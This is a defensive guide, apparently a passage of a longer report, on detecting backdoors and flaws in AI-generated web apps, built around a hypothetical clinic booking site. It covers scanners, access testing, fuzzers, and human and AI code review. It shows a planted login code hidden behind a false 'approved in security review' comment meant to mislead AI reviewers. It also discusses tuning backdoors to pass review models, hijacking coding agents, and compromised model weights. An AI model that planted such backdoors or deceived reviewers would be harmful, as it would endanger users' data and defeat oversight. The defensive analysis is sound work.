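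A scanner can't follow data through every package, so it relies on hand-written summaries of what each library function does with its input. If a function has no summary, the scanner can't follow the data any further. Cao and colleagues found that an ordinary-looking change can make an alert disappear while the flaw remains. An owner who presses "fix" and sees a clean result should still have someone repeat the attack that the alert described. Code that the app fetches only while it runs isn't in the files, so neither method can examine it.

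### Secrets and packages

Secret scanners search a project's files for text that looks like a credential. Some credentials are easy to recognise, such as Supabase's newer secret keys, which have a fixed prefix. The code `clinic-7788` has no standard format and isn't random enough to stand out, so a scanner would probably miss it. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) trains a classifier on a language model's numerical representation of the text, with the aim of detecting credentials that have no fixed format. The paper also notes that developers leave credentials in configuration files and documentation, so a scanner that reads only source code will miss some.

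A dependency audit compares the packages in an app with public records of known vulnerabilities. Replit runs this audit automatically for free and runs a check whenever a new record appears, according to its *Project Security Center*. That would help if an attacker compromised the clinic's calendar package, since the manager is unlikely to follow security news. But an audit can't find a malicious package that nobody has reported.

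Malicious-package detectors read a package's code, which shows what the package can do, and have to infer its purpose. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is difficult because malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. A function that starts another program can run a build step or give an attacker control of the computer. Detectors can infer more from combinations of actions. A package that reads the computer's name is unremarkable, but one that also sends it to an unknown server is probably stealing data. One detector's success rate rose from 3.2% to 79.3% when packages combined collecting data with sending it out.

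### Checks of the database rules

Supabase's *Advisors* describes each of the automatic checks that Supabase runs on a project's live database. Because the checks read the database, they also cover rules that never appeared in the code repository. The clinic's appointments table would set off two of them. One flags policies whose condition is always true, whether it is written as `true` or `1=1`. The other flags tables with several permissive policies, since a row has to satisfy only one of them.

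These checks examine how the rules are written and can't detect whether the rules do what the owner wanted. Supabase's guide to the warning about multiple policies accidentally illustrates this. In its example, a company wants employees to see only lower-ranking colleagues in their own department, but its two policies are joined with OR, so employees can see much more. The suggested fix merges the policies into one but keeps the OR, so the warning would go away and employees could still read about people in other departments.

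The severity levels can mislead as well. An exposed table with a column called `patient_id` gets an error, the most serious level, if row-level security is off. If it is on but a policy gives everyone access, strangers can read the data just as easily, yet the finding is only a warning. The clinic's harmless table of free slots would get the same warning, so the manager could easily learn to ignore it. None of these checks would reveal the fixed login code, because it is in a server function, not the database.

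In 2026 Supabase changed a default that had made mistakes more dangerous. According to Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026), new tables need an explicit grant before browser code can query them. This became the default for new projects on May 30, and Supabase planned to extend it to existing projects on October 30. Tables that already existed keep their old grants. A forgotten table is now more likely to be unreachable than open. However, an agent whose page fails will presumably add the grant, and it may still get the policy wrong.

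### Testing who can reach what

A scanner can't infer the clinic's own access rules any better than an agent can. The manager knows them, and she can write them down without reading any code:

| Request | Visitor | Patient A | Patient B | Receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of free slots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient A's appointments | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patient A's phone number | No | Yes | No | Yes |
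| Doctor's notes on patient A | No | No | No | No |
| Today's appointments, through the staff function | No | No | No | Yes |

A tester then signs in as each person, sends every request directly to the database or the server function, and compares the results with the table. The table has 20 cells, so trying to read, add, change and delete in each one takes 80 requests, which a short program can send in a minute or two.

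The permissive rule would show up twice, because the visitor and patient B would both receive patient A's appointments. In *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes the weakness he found in Lovable apps as database rules that don't match the business logic, and this kind of comparison tests for that mismatch. But the login check would pass the test, because none of the requests contains the secret code.

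### Outbound connections, decoys and logs

If the app sends data out by itself, a tester can record where it goes. The browser's network panel doesn't show requests from server functions. To see those, she needs the host's records or a proxy, which is a relay that all outgoing traffic must pass through. She should change and cancel an appointment as well as book one, since each action may run different code.

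An app can leak data while contacting only familiar addresses. For example, the booking function could add a stranger to the BCC field of every confirmation email, and the app would still contact only the clinic's own email service. The tester should therefore also check that service's list of recipients.

Decoy records can reveal hidden copying of data. The manager creates an invented patient with an email address that she uses nowhere else. If a phishing message arrives there, somebody has probably copied the record. A second decoy can help show how the copying happened. Suppose she enters one decoy through the booking form and adds the other directly to the database. Mail to the form decoy alone suggests that something is copying form submissions, while mail to both suggests that somebody has read the whole table. Receiving no mail is only weak evidence that the records are safe, because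 a thief might never use the stolen addresses.

Database logs can show that someone has already used an opening. Warning signs include a single request for hundreds of rows, patients' details going to someone who hadn't signed in, and use of the service key from an unfamiliar address. Use of the fixed login code is hard to spot in these logs because the server function makes the same query with the same key whether the request came from the receptionist or a stranger. The function's own log would show which it was if it records who was signed in. Logs also expire, and they contain no trace of an opening that nobody has used.

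### Why a test can miss a rare trigger

The code `clinic-7788` has 11 characters. Even a tester who knew that length, and knew that each character was a lower-case letter, a digit or a hyphen, would face 37¹¹ possibilities, or about 180 quadrillion. Trying them all at a thousand guesses a second would take more than five million years, and a billion guesses would have about one chance in 180 million of succeeding. A real tester wouldn't know that a code existed, or which part of a request it belonged in. A trigger could also be a date or a particular patient's name. An app can therefore handle any number of ordinary requests correctly and still contain a backdoor that none of them triggered.

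A fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, can find a secret word in far fewer guesses if it can see which parts of the code each input reaches. As *ROSA* explains, newer fuzzers can split the comparison with the secret word into single characters. When the first character is right, the app gets slightly further, so the fuzzer keeps that character and works on the next. In the ideal case, the clinic's code would take at most 11 × 37 guesses, or 407. This doesn't work if the app checks a digital signature instead of a fixed word, because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as a completely wrong one. The backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a compression library, in 2024 used a cryptographic check, and people discovered it because it affected performance.

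The fuzzer also needs a way to detect a backdoor, since triggering one doesn't crash the program. *ROSA* uses the example of sudo, a Unix program, altered to accept the password `let_me_in` from anybody. The tool tries wrong passwords and records the requests the program makes to the operating system. Nearly every wrong password leads to an error message, but `let_me_in` runs a command.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) turns this idea into a ten-minute test called Lily, which compares each new version of a program with the previous one. Lily reports behaviour that is new and unusual, and points to the lines that cause it. For vsFTPd, a file server that someone backdoored in 2011, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

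Lily reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average, and its developers don't guarantee that it will hit a trigger. It also can't find a backdoor that was there from the start, and the agent may have written the one in the clinic's site in the first version. A request with the secret code makes the clinic's server do the same work as a request from the receptionist, so it may not look unusual.

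### Measured detection rates

Researchers have tested scanners separately on ordinary flaws and on deliberately malicious code, and the scanners perform much worse on ordinary flaws. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared two scanners with human judgements of AI-generated code, 39% of which was vulnerable. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran Semgrep on nearly 20,000 pieces of C and C++ code, some with a known vulnerability and some after developers had fixed it. *QLCoder* (2025) tested CodeQL, the data-flow scanner that GitHub uses, on known vulnerabilities in Java projects.

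| Scanner | Tested on | Flaws it caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | AI-generated code | 54% | 48% of its alerts |
| CodeQL | AI-generated code | 34% | 33% of its alerts |
| Semgrep | C and C++ code | 46.5% | 47.9% of the fixed versions |
| CodeQL | Java projects | 20% | About 95% of its alerts on average |

In the C and C++ test, Semgrep did no better than chance at telling vulnerable code from repaired code. It may still be useful on a web app, where it uses different rules, but a clean result is weak evidence that the code is secure.

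Some false alarms are avoidable. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes a manual review of 500 of them, which fell into recurring patterns. Adjusting CodeQL's queries removed 81.8%. However, the researchers tested the adjustments on the same kinds of false alarm they had designed them to remove, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar projects.

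Guo and colleagues ran 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. The table also includes Stringer, an older static tool that was compared with *ROSA* on the same 17 programs.

| Tool | Tested on | Backdoors or malware it caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ROSA* | 17 programs with backdoors | All 17, in an hour and a half on average | About seven behaviours for a person to check |
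| Stringer | The same 17 programs | 4 | 44 times as many as *ROSA* |
| Lily | Single changes | 90% of runs | 0.2% |
| Lily | Whole releases | 83% of runs | 4.3% |
| IntelGuard | npm packages | 93.8% | 1.5% of harmless packages |
| GuardDog | npm packages | 89.9% | 2.5% of harmless packages |
| GENIE | npm packages | 46.1% | 0.1% of harmless packages |
| Packj, static mode | npm packages | 98.7% | 86% of harmless packages |

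These rates look good partly because about 80% of the malicious packages made no attempt to evade detection. One detector's success rate fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023, after attackers began writing shorter, plainer code that resembled ordinary packages.

The detectors were also weakest against the kind of attack the clinic is most exposed to, packages that inject malicious content into web pages. GuardDog caught only 27% of these packages and IntelGuard caught 62.5%, because the detectors analyse code that runs on a server. A poisoned booking calendar would probably attack in this way. None of the tests in the second table used an AI-built web app, so nobody knows how well these tools would find a secret login in one.

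### The scanners inside Lovable and Replit

Lovable's first scanner had trouble detecting access rules that existed but didn't work. Palmer had reported open databases to the company in March 2025. According to Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, the scan Lovable released on April 24 checked whether a table had row-level security but not whether the policies kept strangers out. The clinic's permissive rule would have passed. Superblocks is a competitor, but Lovable also conceded in 2025 that its scan sometimes missed incorrect database settings, and it offered an AI reviewer to catch more of them.

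Palmer published the weakness on May 29, 2025, as CVE-2025-48757. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes strangers reading or writing to the tables of generated sites. It also records that Lovable disputes the entry because, according to the company, each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the app's data. Palmer similarly argued that Lovable's design shifts the burden of security onto whoever builds the app, but he meant this as a criticism.

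By November 2026 Lovable had two scans. The Quick scan runs every time an owner publishes, takes seconds, and looks for missing row-level security and for rules that give everyone access. It also audits dependencies but reports only critical vulnerabilities. The Deep scan reads all the app's code and looks for problems such as sign-in checks that an attacker could bypass and server functions that ignore the database's rules. With one exception, it runs only when somebody starts it or an Enterprise customer schedules it.

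The clinic's manager would therefore get a warning about the permissive rule automatically. The fixed login code would go unexamined unless she started a Deep scan, which is free. Even then, she could miss a database trigger or scheduled job, since neither appears in Lovable's list of what the Quick scan covers. A critical finding doesn't necessarily stop her from publishing. An administrator can turn on a setting that blocks publishing in that case, but Lovable mentions it being on by default only for new Enterprise workspaces that Lovable creates.

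Replit offers paying customers a scan that combines Semgrep, a privacy scanner called HoundDog.ai and an AI model. The scan maps the app's pages and data flows, then uses that map to assess each finding. It can take up to 15 minutes. A separate, higher level of scan also attacks the running app from outside. Lovable offers a similar option through Aikido, a security company whose AI agents try to exploit the app. According to Lovable, these agents confirm each problem with a real attack before reporting it.

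There is little independent evidence about these scanners. OX Security's small test of Lovable's scanner involved an earlier version and an ordinary mistake, not a deliberate backdoor. Even with better detection, a platform company's own scanner would be weak evidence that an app is clean if someone inside the company were planting backdoors.

### How many alerts would be real

Nobody knows how many AI-built apps contain a backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 1 in 1,000, and that a scanner catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean apps. Out of 10,000 apps, 10 have a backdoor and the scanner flags eight. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500. Only eight of the 508 alerts are real, which is 1.6%. In general, if p is the share of apps with a backdoor, c the share of those that the scanner catches, and f its false-alarm rate:

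share of alerts that are real = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

If the same scanner searched for exposed personal data instead, and 21% of apps exposed it, as Crissy Field's scan suggests, it would raise 1,680 true alerts and 395 false ones. That means 81% of its alerts would be real. The share of real alerts depends on how common the problem is, so a tool that works well on flaws can be nearly useless as evidence that someone planted a backdoor. For the same reason, figures from tests with many malicious packages don't carry over to settings with few. In Guo and colleagues' test, where almost half of the packages were malicious, 97% of GuardDog's alerts were correct. If 1 in 1,000 packages were malicious, the figure would be about 3.5%.

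A second test helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes. Here each further test has the same rates as the scanner and examines only the apps flagged so far:

| After | Apps with a backdoor still flagged | Clean apps still flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 8 | About 500 | 1.6% |
| Two tests | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| Three tests | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

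The price is that each test also discards some real cases. After three tests, nearly half of the backdoors have escaped.

Two scanners with similar rules aren't independent, because innocent code that triggers a false alarm in one will probably trigger one in the other. Lovable says its scanner and coding agent also share a "security memory" of findings the owner has dismissed, and that this reduces repeated alerts. But if an owner dismisses a real problem by mistake, both might treat it as settled.

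A static scan and a live test work better together. No outside tester would guess `clinic-7788`, but once a scanner has flagged the line containing it, the tester can send that code to the staff function and see whether patients' records come back. If they do, the opening is real, though the test can't show who put it there or why.

Teams that search package registries handle the same problem by keeping false alarms extremely rare. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a search of 64,348 new packages on PyPI that raised 144 alerts, of which 113 were correct. A false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced about 3,200 false alerts instead of 31. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that produced about two and a half correct alerts and two false ones a day. Other PyPI detectors have had false-alarm rates of 15% to 30%, which meant more than 4,000 false alerts a week. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*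 (2026) warns that this leads organisations to turn off their security tools.

A clean result also provides less assurance than it seems to. In the example with 10,000 apps, two of the roughly 9,500 that pass the scanner have a backdoor. Passing therefore lowers the chance that an app has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700.

### Checks for an owner who can't program

The clinic's manager could carry out or commission these checks in order, ideally before any real patient uses the site:

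1. Fill the site with invented patients and write the table of who may see what.
2. Run every scan that the platform offers. Lovable recommends a Deep scan before a public launch or before the app starts handling users' data. For each serious finding, ask which "No" in the table it would turn into a "Yes".
3. Sign in as one invented patient, copy the web address of her booking, and try to open it as another patient and in a private browser window. This tests only the pages, so the database could still be open.
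4. Go through the lists of users, keys, database triggers, scheduled jobs and recent deployments. Ask for an explanation of anything unfamiliar, and disable whatever nobody can explain.
5. Hire a tester from outside the platform company. Provide the table and an account for each role, and ask for a direct request for every cell, a list of all outbound addresses, and a reading of the code that decides who may sign in or see staff pages. Also ask for a written list of what the tester did not examine.
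6. Leave two decoy patients in the live app, one entered through the form and one added directly to the database, and check their email regularly.
7. Repeat the scans and the table of requests whenever the agent changes sign-in, the database or a server function. Compare the lists in the settings too, even after a change that was supposed to be cosmetic.
8. If a check finds a suspicious opening, save the code, the chat history and the logs, then close the opening and replace any exposed keys. Asking the agent to fix it first could overwrite the evidence of how it got there.

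## Code review by people and by AI models

A scanner can detect a function in the clinic's app that returns patients' records, but it takes a reviewer who knows what the manager requested to tell whether anybody asked for it. Review is therefore one of the few checks that could catch the fixed login code, if somebody looks for it. In experiments, most developers missed security flaws unless they recognised the pattern or were told to look for security problems. AI models can read far more code than people can, but in a recent test on real flaws, the best model missed almost half when reviewing individual changes. A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

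### Tracing each part of the app to a request

A reviewer can list everything the booking site does and ask who wanted it. The manager's messages to the agent are the record to check against:

| Part of the app | Request behind it | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Page of free slots | Patients should be able to pick a slot | Accepts it |
| Password-reset page | None, but patients with accounts will need one | Accepts it after reading the code |
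| Function that returns the day's appointments | Staff should see the day's appointments | Accepts the function, then reads its login check |
| The `code` value in that login check | None | Asks what it is for, and removes it if nobody knows |
| Third staff account | None | Disables it and looks for whoever created it |
| Connection to the email service | Patients should get a confirmation | Checks what it sends, and to whom |
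| Connection to an unfamiliar address | None | Saves the evidence, then blocks it |

Guo and colleagues call the difficulty of inferring a program's purpose from its code the "capability-intent gap". The manager can't read the code, but she knows what the app is for. An engineer or an AI model could fill in the first column for her, and she could fill in much of the second.

The reviewer has to trace the reason for the code back to something the manager wrote. If the reviewer asks the agent why a page loads an outside script, the agent may answer that the calendar's setup guide required it. It would give the same answer if an attacker had written the guide, so a reviewer who accepts it has confirmed only that the agent followed the guide.

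Tracing works best on things that somebody added. A missing database rule gives the reviewer nothing to list, who therefore also needs the manager's table of who may see what. A backdoor can also hide inside code that the manager asked for. For example, a hidden extra recipient could be in the function that sends confirmation emails.

### How often people find security flaws

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) quotes the security organisation OWASP, which calls secure code review "probably the single-most effective technique" for finding security bugs early. It also describes experiments in which many reviewers missed security bugs that were easy to spot.

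*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 146 people, most of them software developers, were asked to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The participants didn't know the study was about security. Some received code that let a user insert commands into a database query, a well-known flaw. Others received code that accepted a negative number, which a user could exploit.

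In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code wrote passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with the outdated MD5 method. Some participants received no special instructions, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security issues.

| Planted flaw | Instructions | Reviewers who found it |
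|---|---|---|
| Commands in a database query | General review | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Negative number accepted | General review | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Passwords in an error log | General review | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Passwords in an error log | Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 for passwords | General review | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| MD5 for passwords | Look for security issues | 25 of 41 (61%) |

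Telling people to look for security problems made a large difference, but adding a checklist had no significant further effect, even when the researchers cut it to seven items that suited the code. Lack of knowledge also seems to limit reviewers. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them try again, but 60 of the 146 still didn't find it. Some mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

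These participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and professionals paid to audit code might do better. Two security engineers who tried out the 2022 task found both flaws. But in an older experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate.

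None of these experiments included a deliberate backdoor. The fixed login code is probably closer to the database flaw, since an experienced reviewer can recognise it at a glance. A missing access rule is more like the negative number, because the reviewer has to notice that a check isn't there.

People who build software with an AI assistant may look for security problems even less. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that a page for editing profiles took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit any account. In the clinic's app, the same mistake would let one patient change another's phone number. The other participant found a problem by asking the assistant whether there were any other security concerns, a question the clinic's manager could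 also ask.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a compression program included in most versions of Linux. In 2024 two of its releases contained a backdoor that could have given one party access to a very large number of servers. The attack took more than two years:

1. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project. Other accounts, probably fake, put pressure on its maintainer, Lasse Collin, and Jia Tan eventually gained a maintainer's permissions.
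2. Jia Tan put malicious code into the project's public repository, hidden inside two compressed files that did nothing by themselves.
3. The downloadable releases also contained an altered build script that wasn't in the repository. On certain Linux systems, the script extracted the hidden code and built it into the program.
4. Some Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH, which people use to log in to servers remotely, in a way that made it load part of XZ Utils. The backdoor used this connection to change how OpenSSH worked, so that anyone with a particular private key could run commands on the server.

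XZ Utils 5.6.0 came out in February 2024 with the backdoor in it, and 5.6.1 followed. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was investigating slow performance on a development version of Debian, a Linux distribution. He saw that remote logins were using too much processing power and causing errors in a memory-checking tool, and he traced the problem to XZ Utils. The backdoor became public on March 29, before the affected versions had reached most servers.

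Freund found the backdoor while looking into a performance problem, and he might have missed a more efficient one. Some people would still count this as a success for open code, since he could trace the problem to its source without anyone's permission. But ordinary review had already failed, partly because the culprit had become one of the people who approve releases. Reading the repository wouldn't have revealed the altered script, so a reviewer would have had to compare the release with the repository and ask why they differed.

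The clinic's app has less protection than XZ Utils had, because the agent often publishes the code it writes without anyone else's approval and no outside developer is measuring how fast the login page responds. Fixing a backdoor also doesn't remove it from every copy. In August 2025, researchers found the XZ backdoor in at least 35 packaged Linux systems still available for download.

### What happened to review when AI wrote the code

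Professional teams have people who can read code, but those people have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
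|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read these carefully, but they clearly had less time for each one.

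The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign that AI-written changes needed more bug fixes soon afterwards. However, developers undo changes that cause trouble, so an unused backdoor would give them no such reason to undo the change that added it. The researchers also say that these measures of quality miss defects and incidents. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may not have changed as much.

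A wider sample shows a smaller overall change, with the least review among people who rely most on agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Throughout the period, a second person reviewed about 80% of those without detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request.

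### AI reviewers on real flaws

The most relevant test of AI reviewers comes from Airbnb. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) used vulnerabilities that the company had already confirmed and fixed. In separate versions of the test, a model reviewed either the pull request that had introduced a flaw or the repository as it stood just before the fix. The model wasn't told whether there was anything to find. A second model then judged whether the first model's findings would have led a developer to fix the known flaw.

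| Model | Flaws found in 40 pull requests | Flaws found in 49 repositories | Average tool calls (pull request / repository) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61% | 11 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71% | 25 / 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 37% | 6 / 16 |

There were so few flaws that the differences between models could be due to chance, except for GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests. GPT-5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own findings, and each test ran only once.

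The models found more when they searched a repository than when they reviewed pull requests, probably because the repository instructions called for a full audit and put less emphasis on leaving out doubtful findings. Opus 4.7 dismissed 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. These tended to be small changes, such as one altered setting, and an agent might make a change like that during an unrelated task, such as changing the colour of a button. However, the repository test gave the models a list of files to audit, so it was easier than searching an unfamiliar project from scratch.

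Results on single functions are a poor guide to either task. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite earlier work in which performance on self-contained coding exercises didn't carry over to whole repositories, but that work tested how securely models write code, not how well they review it. An access rule often depends on several files. In the Airbnb test, all three models had trouble following data through a long chain of services. Data should be easier to follow in the clinic's small app.

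All three models also consistently missed errors in business logic and failed to flag fields that only certain people should see. They had no information about which fields Airbnb considered internal. A model reviewing the clinic's app would also lack the rule that the receptionist shouldn't read doctors' notes, so the manager should give the model her access table.

### False alarms, cost and malicious packages

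The Airbnb test didn't measure false alarms. On the repositories where Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw, it reported an average of five other problems, some of which may have been real. An owner who can't read code would have trouble telling which. She might ask another AI to sort them, as in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), where Claude Code reviewed nine scripts that three models had written. It reported 45 findings, then merged the duplicates to leave 17. Merging shortened the list but didn't show which findings were correct.

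Small models that run on a person's own computer may be much worse. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three of them on 224 Python files, and a substantial share of the problems they reported were false alarms. Even the best, qwen2.5, performed poorly. Training models specifically for security review may help. *SecureReviewer* (2025) did this and achieved an F1 score 17% higher than the best existing model's. F1 combines the share of problems caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

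The best combination of tools that Guo and colleagues tested for detecting malicious packages included a language model and reached an F1 of 97.0%. A pair of tools without a language model reached 95.2%, only 1.8 points lower.

Longer reasoning didn't guarantee better results. SocketAI, a detector that reviews its own answer over three rounds, takes 57 times as long as the simpler GuardDog, which needs 2.55 seconds per package. Yet the share of malicious packages SocketAI caught was 49 percentage points lower than that of a method that called a model only once but gave it relevant knowledge.

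Long files cost more to review, and parts of them may go unread. *CASHEWS* (2026), which presents a tool for preparing source code before a model reads it, collected 4,884 npm files, about a tenth of which exceeded 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In the Airbnb test, each read of a file stopped at 50,000 characters. If a reviewer has a limit like this, the owner needs to know which parts of the app it didn't read.

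*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) distinguishes between flagging a package as malicious and identifying the code that makes it malicious. Flagging a package may be enough for the owner of a booking site, because she can remove the whole package. If the malicious code is in the site itself, she needs to know which lines to remove, because she can't discard the whole site.

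### The chance that two reviewers both miss a backdoor

Having one AI check another sounds like a way around these weaknesses. How much it helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same things. Suppose each misses a share p of backdoors. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same backdoors. Then:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

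The first term is the chance for two unrelated reviewers. The second adds the overlap, which comes from the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability. If each reviewer misses 30%:

- with r = 0, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%;
- with r = 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%;
- with r = 1, both miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

In the middle case, the second reviewer misses 65% of the backdoors that the first misses (19.5 divided by 30). An owner who knew only that each reviewer catches 70% of backdoors would expect the second to help much more.

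The same calculation applies to people. In the 2022 experiment, 54% of one group missed the passwords in the error log even though they had been told to look for security issues. Two such reviewers would both miss that flaw 29% of the time if their misses were independent, and 42% of the time if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri don't report the correlation between their models' misses, but their totals limit how many flaws two models could both have missed. On pull requests, GPT-5.5 found 21 of the 40 flaws and Sonnet 4.6 found 13. If they never found the same flaw, together they missed six (15%). If Sonnet found only flaws that GPT-5.5 also found, together they missed 19 (47.5%). If their misses were independent, they would have missed about 32% together.

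Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If two independent reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of clean apps and the owner investigates whenever either objects, the owner would investigate 9.75% of clean apps. As with repeated scans, requiring both to object would reduce false alarms but let more backdoors through.

The formula also holds only if both reviewers examine the change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review partly replaced human review, so many changes had an AI reviewer instead of a human one.

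### Reviews by the same model and by different models

Two copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. In three cases at Airbnb, GPT-5.5 read a file containing the same well-known dangerous function call and reported nothing. A second copy would probably have missed it too. If someone has put a backdoor in the model itself, the trigger might also affect the copy doing the review. A reviewer that sees the agent's chat history may also accept the reasoning that led to the mistake.

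A second review by the same model can still be useful if the task changes. Sonnet 4.6's results on pull requests and on repositories differed greatly, which suggests that a model can miss a flaw in one kind of review and find it in another, although the two sets of flaws weren't identical. An owner could start a new session without the chat history and ask for an audit of the whole project instead of a check of the latest change.

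Using a different model should lower the correlation, and the Airbnb test gives examples. Sonnet 4.6 identified the dangerous function call that GPT-5.5 had ignored. In another case, both models detected odd code that bypassed an access check. Sonnet described it as unconventional, while GPT-5.5 identified that a stranger could use it to act on behalf of any user. But the models also shared weaknesses, so a third or fourth model might not find what the first two had missed. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri leave open whether chaining models with different strengths works better than using either alone.

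These examples all concern accidental flaws. A deliberate culprit could test a backdoor against popular review models and keep only a version that all of them approve, which would raise both p and r. A separate field studies how to supervise a model that is trying to deceive its overseers.

### Reviewers misled by the code they read

Code contains text written for people, and that text can influence a reviewer's judgement. Somebody could disguise the clinic's backdoor like this:

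```js
// Audit access required by the clinic's insurer.
// Approved in security review.
if (code === "clinic-7788") return true;
```

The comment gives a false reason for the line to exist. It doesn't tell the reviewer to do anything, so a filter for planted instructions might let it through. It could also mislead two models that both read it, making their errors more alike even if different companies built them.

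Code can also falsely reassure a reviewer when nobody meant to deceive. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes stopped after finding an access check on a neighbouring function, without confirming that the check covered the function under review. A human participant in the 2022 experiment made a similar assumption, missing the outdated password protection because they expected another part of the software to configure it.

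More forceful text could take control of an AI reviewer, as when researchers hijacked Claude Code and Codex through a library the agents were assessing. The Airbnb reviewers could only read files, list folders and search for file names. A reviewer with only those tools can't run an attacker's command, but it can still reach the wrong conclusion.

As a precaution, a model can review the code a second time with the comments removed. This should supplement the first review, because it also removes honest explanations and leaves misleading function names in place. The reviewer should then check any reason given in the comments against the manager's requests. If she never mentioned an insurer, the comment doesn't justify the login code, and she can say so without understanding the code itself.

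## What trust in generated code requires

A reviewer can read every line of the clinic's app without examining the tools that produced it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how much this can matter in his Turing Award lecture. His argument applies only partly to coding agents, because they produce source code that people can read. An owner can therefore have good reasons to trust a particular app without knowing whether the model that wrote it is trustworthy. She can also limit the damage in case that trust is misplaced.

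### Thompson's compiler attack

A compiler translates source code into a binary, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version translates the next one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless consequence of this. Suppose programmers want C to recognise a new symbol for a vertical tab. The existing compiler doesn't know the symbol, so they first write the tab's numeric code, 11, in the compiler's source. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the number with the symbol. Every later compiler will pass on the 11, even though it no longer appears in the source.

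A backdoor can persist in the same way:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. Whenever the compiler translated `login`, the result would also accept a password that he knew.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the result.
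3. He compiled the altered source once and installed the binary as the official compiler.
4. He could then delete both additions from the source. Whenever somebody compiled the clean version, the installed binary would put them back.

The source code of both `login` and the compiler would now look clean, but `login` would still have a backdoor, and recompiling everything wouldn't remove it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that he could have used other tools or even the hardware for the same attack. Taken literally, this means that people can trust almost no software. In the lecture's subtitle, Thompson is more practical and suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the program.

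In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) compares a model's weights to Thompson's compiler binary because nobody can read them and an outside company updates them. A compromise in the weights, or in the servers that run the model, could affect every program the agent writes. Roesner and Kohno demonstrated a related attack on agents that modify themselves.

### Wheeler's test with a second compiler

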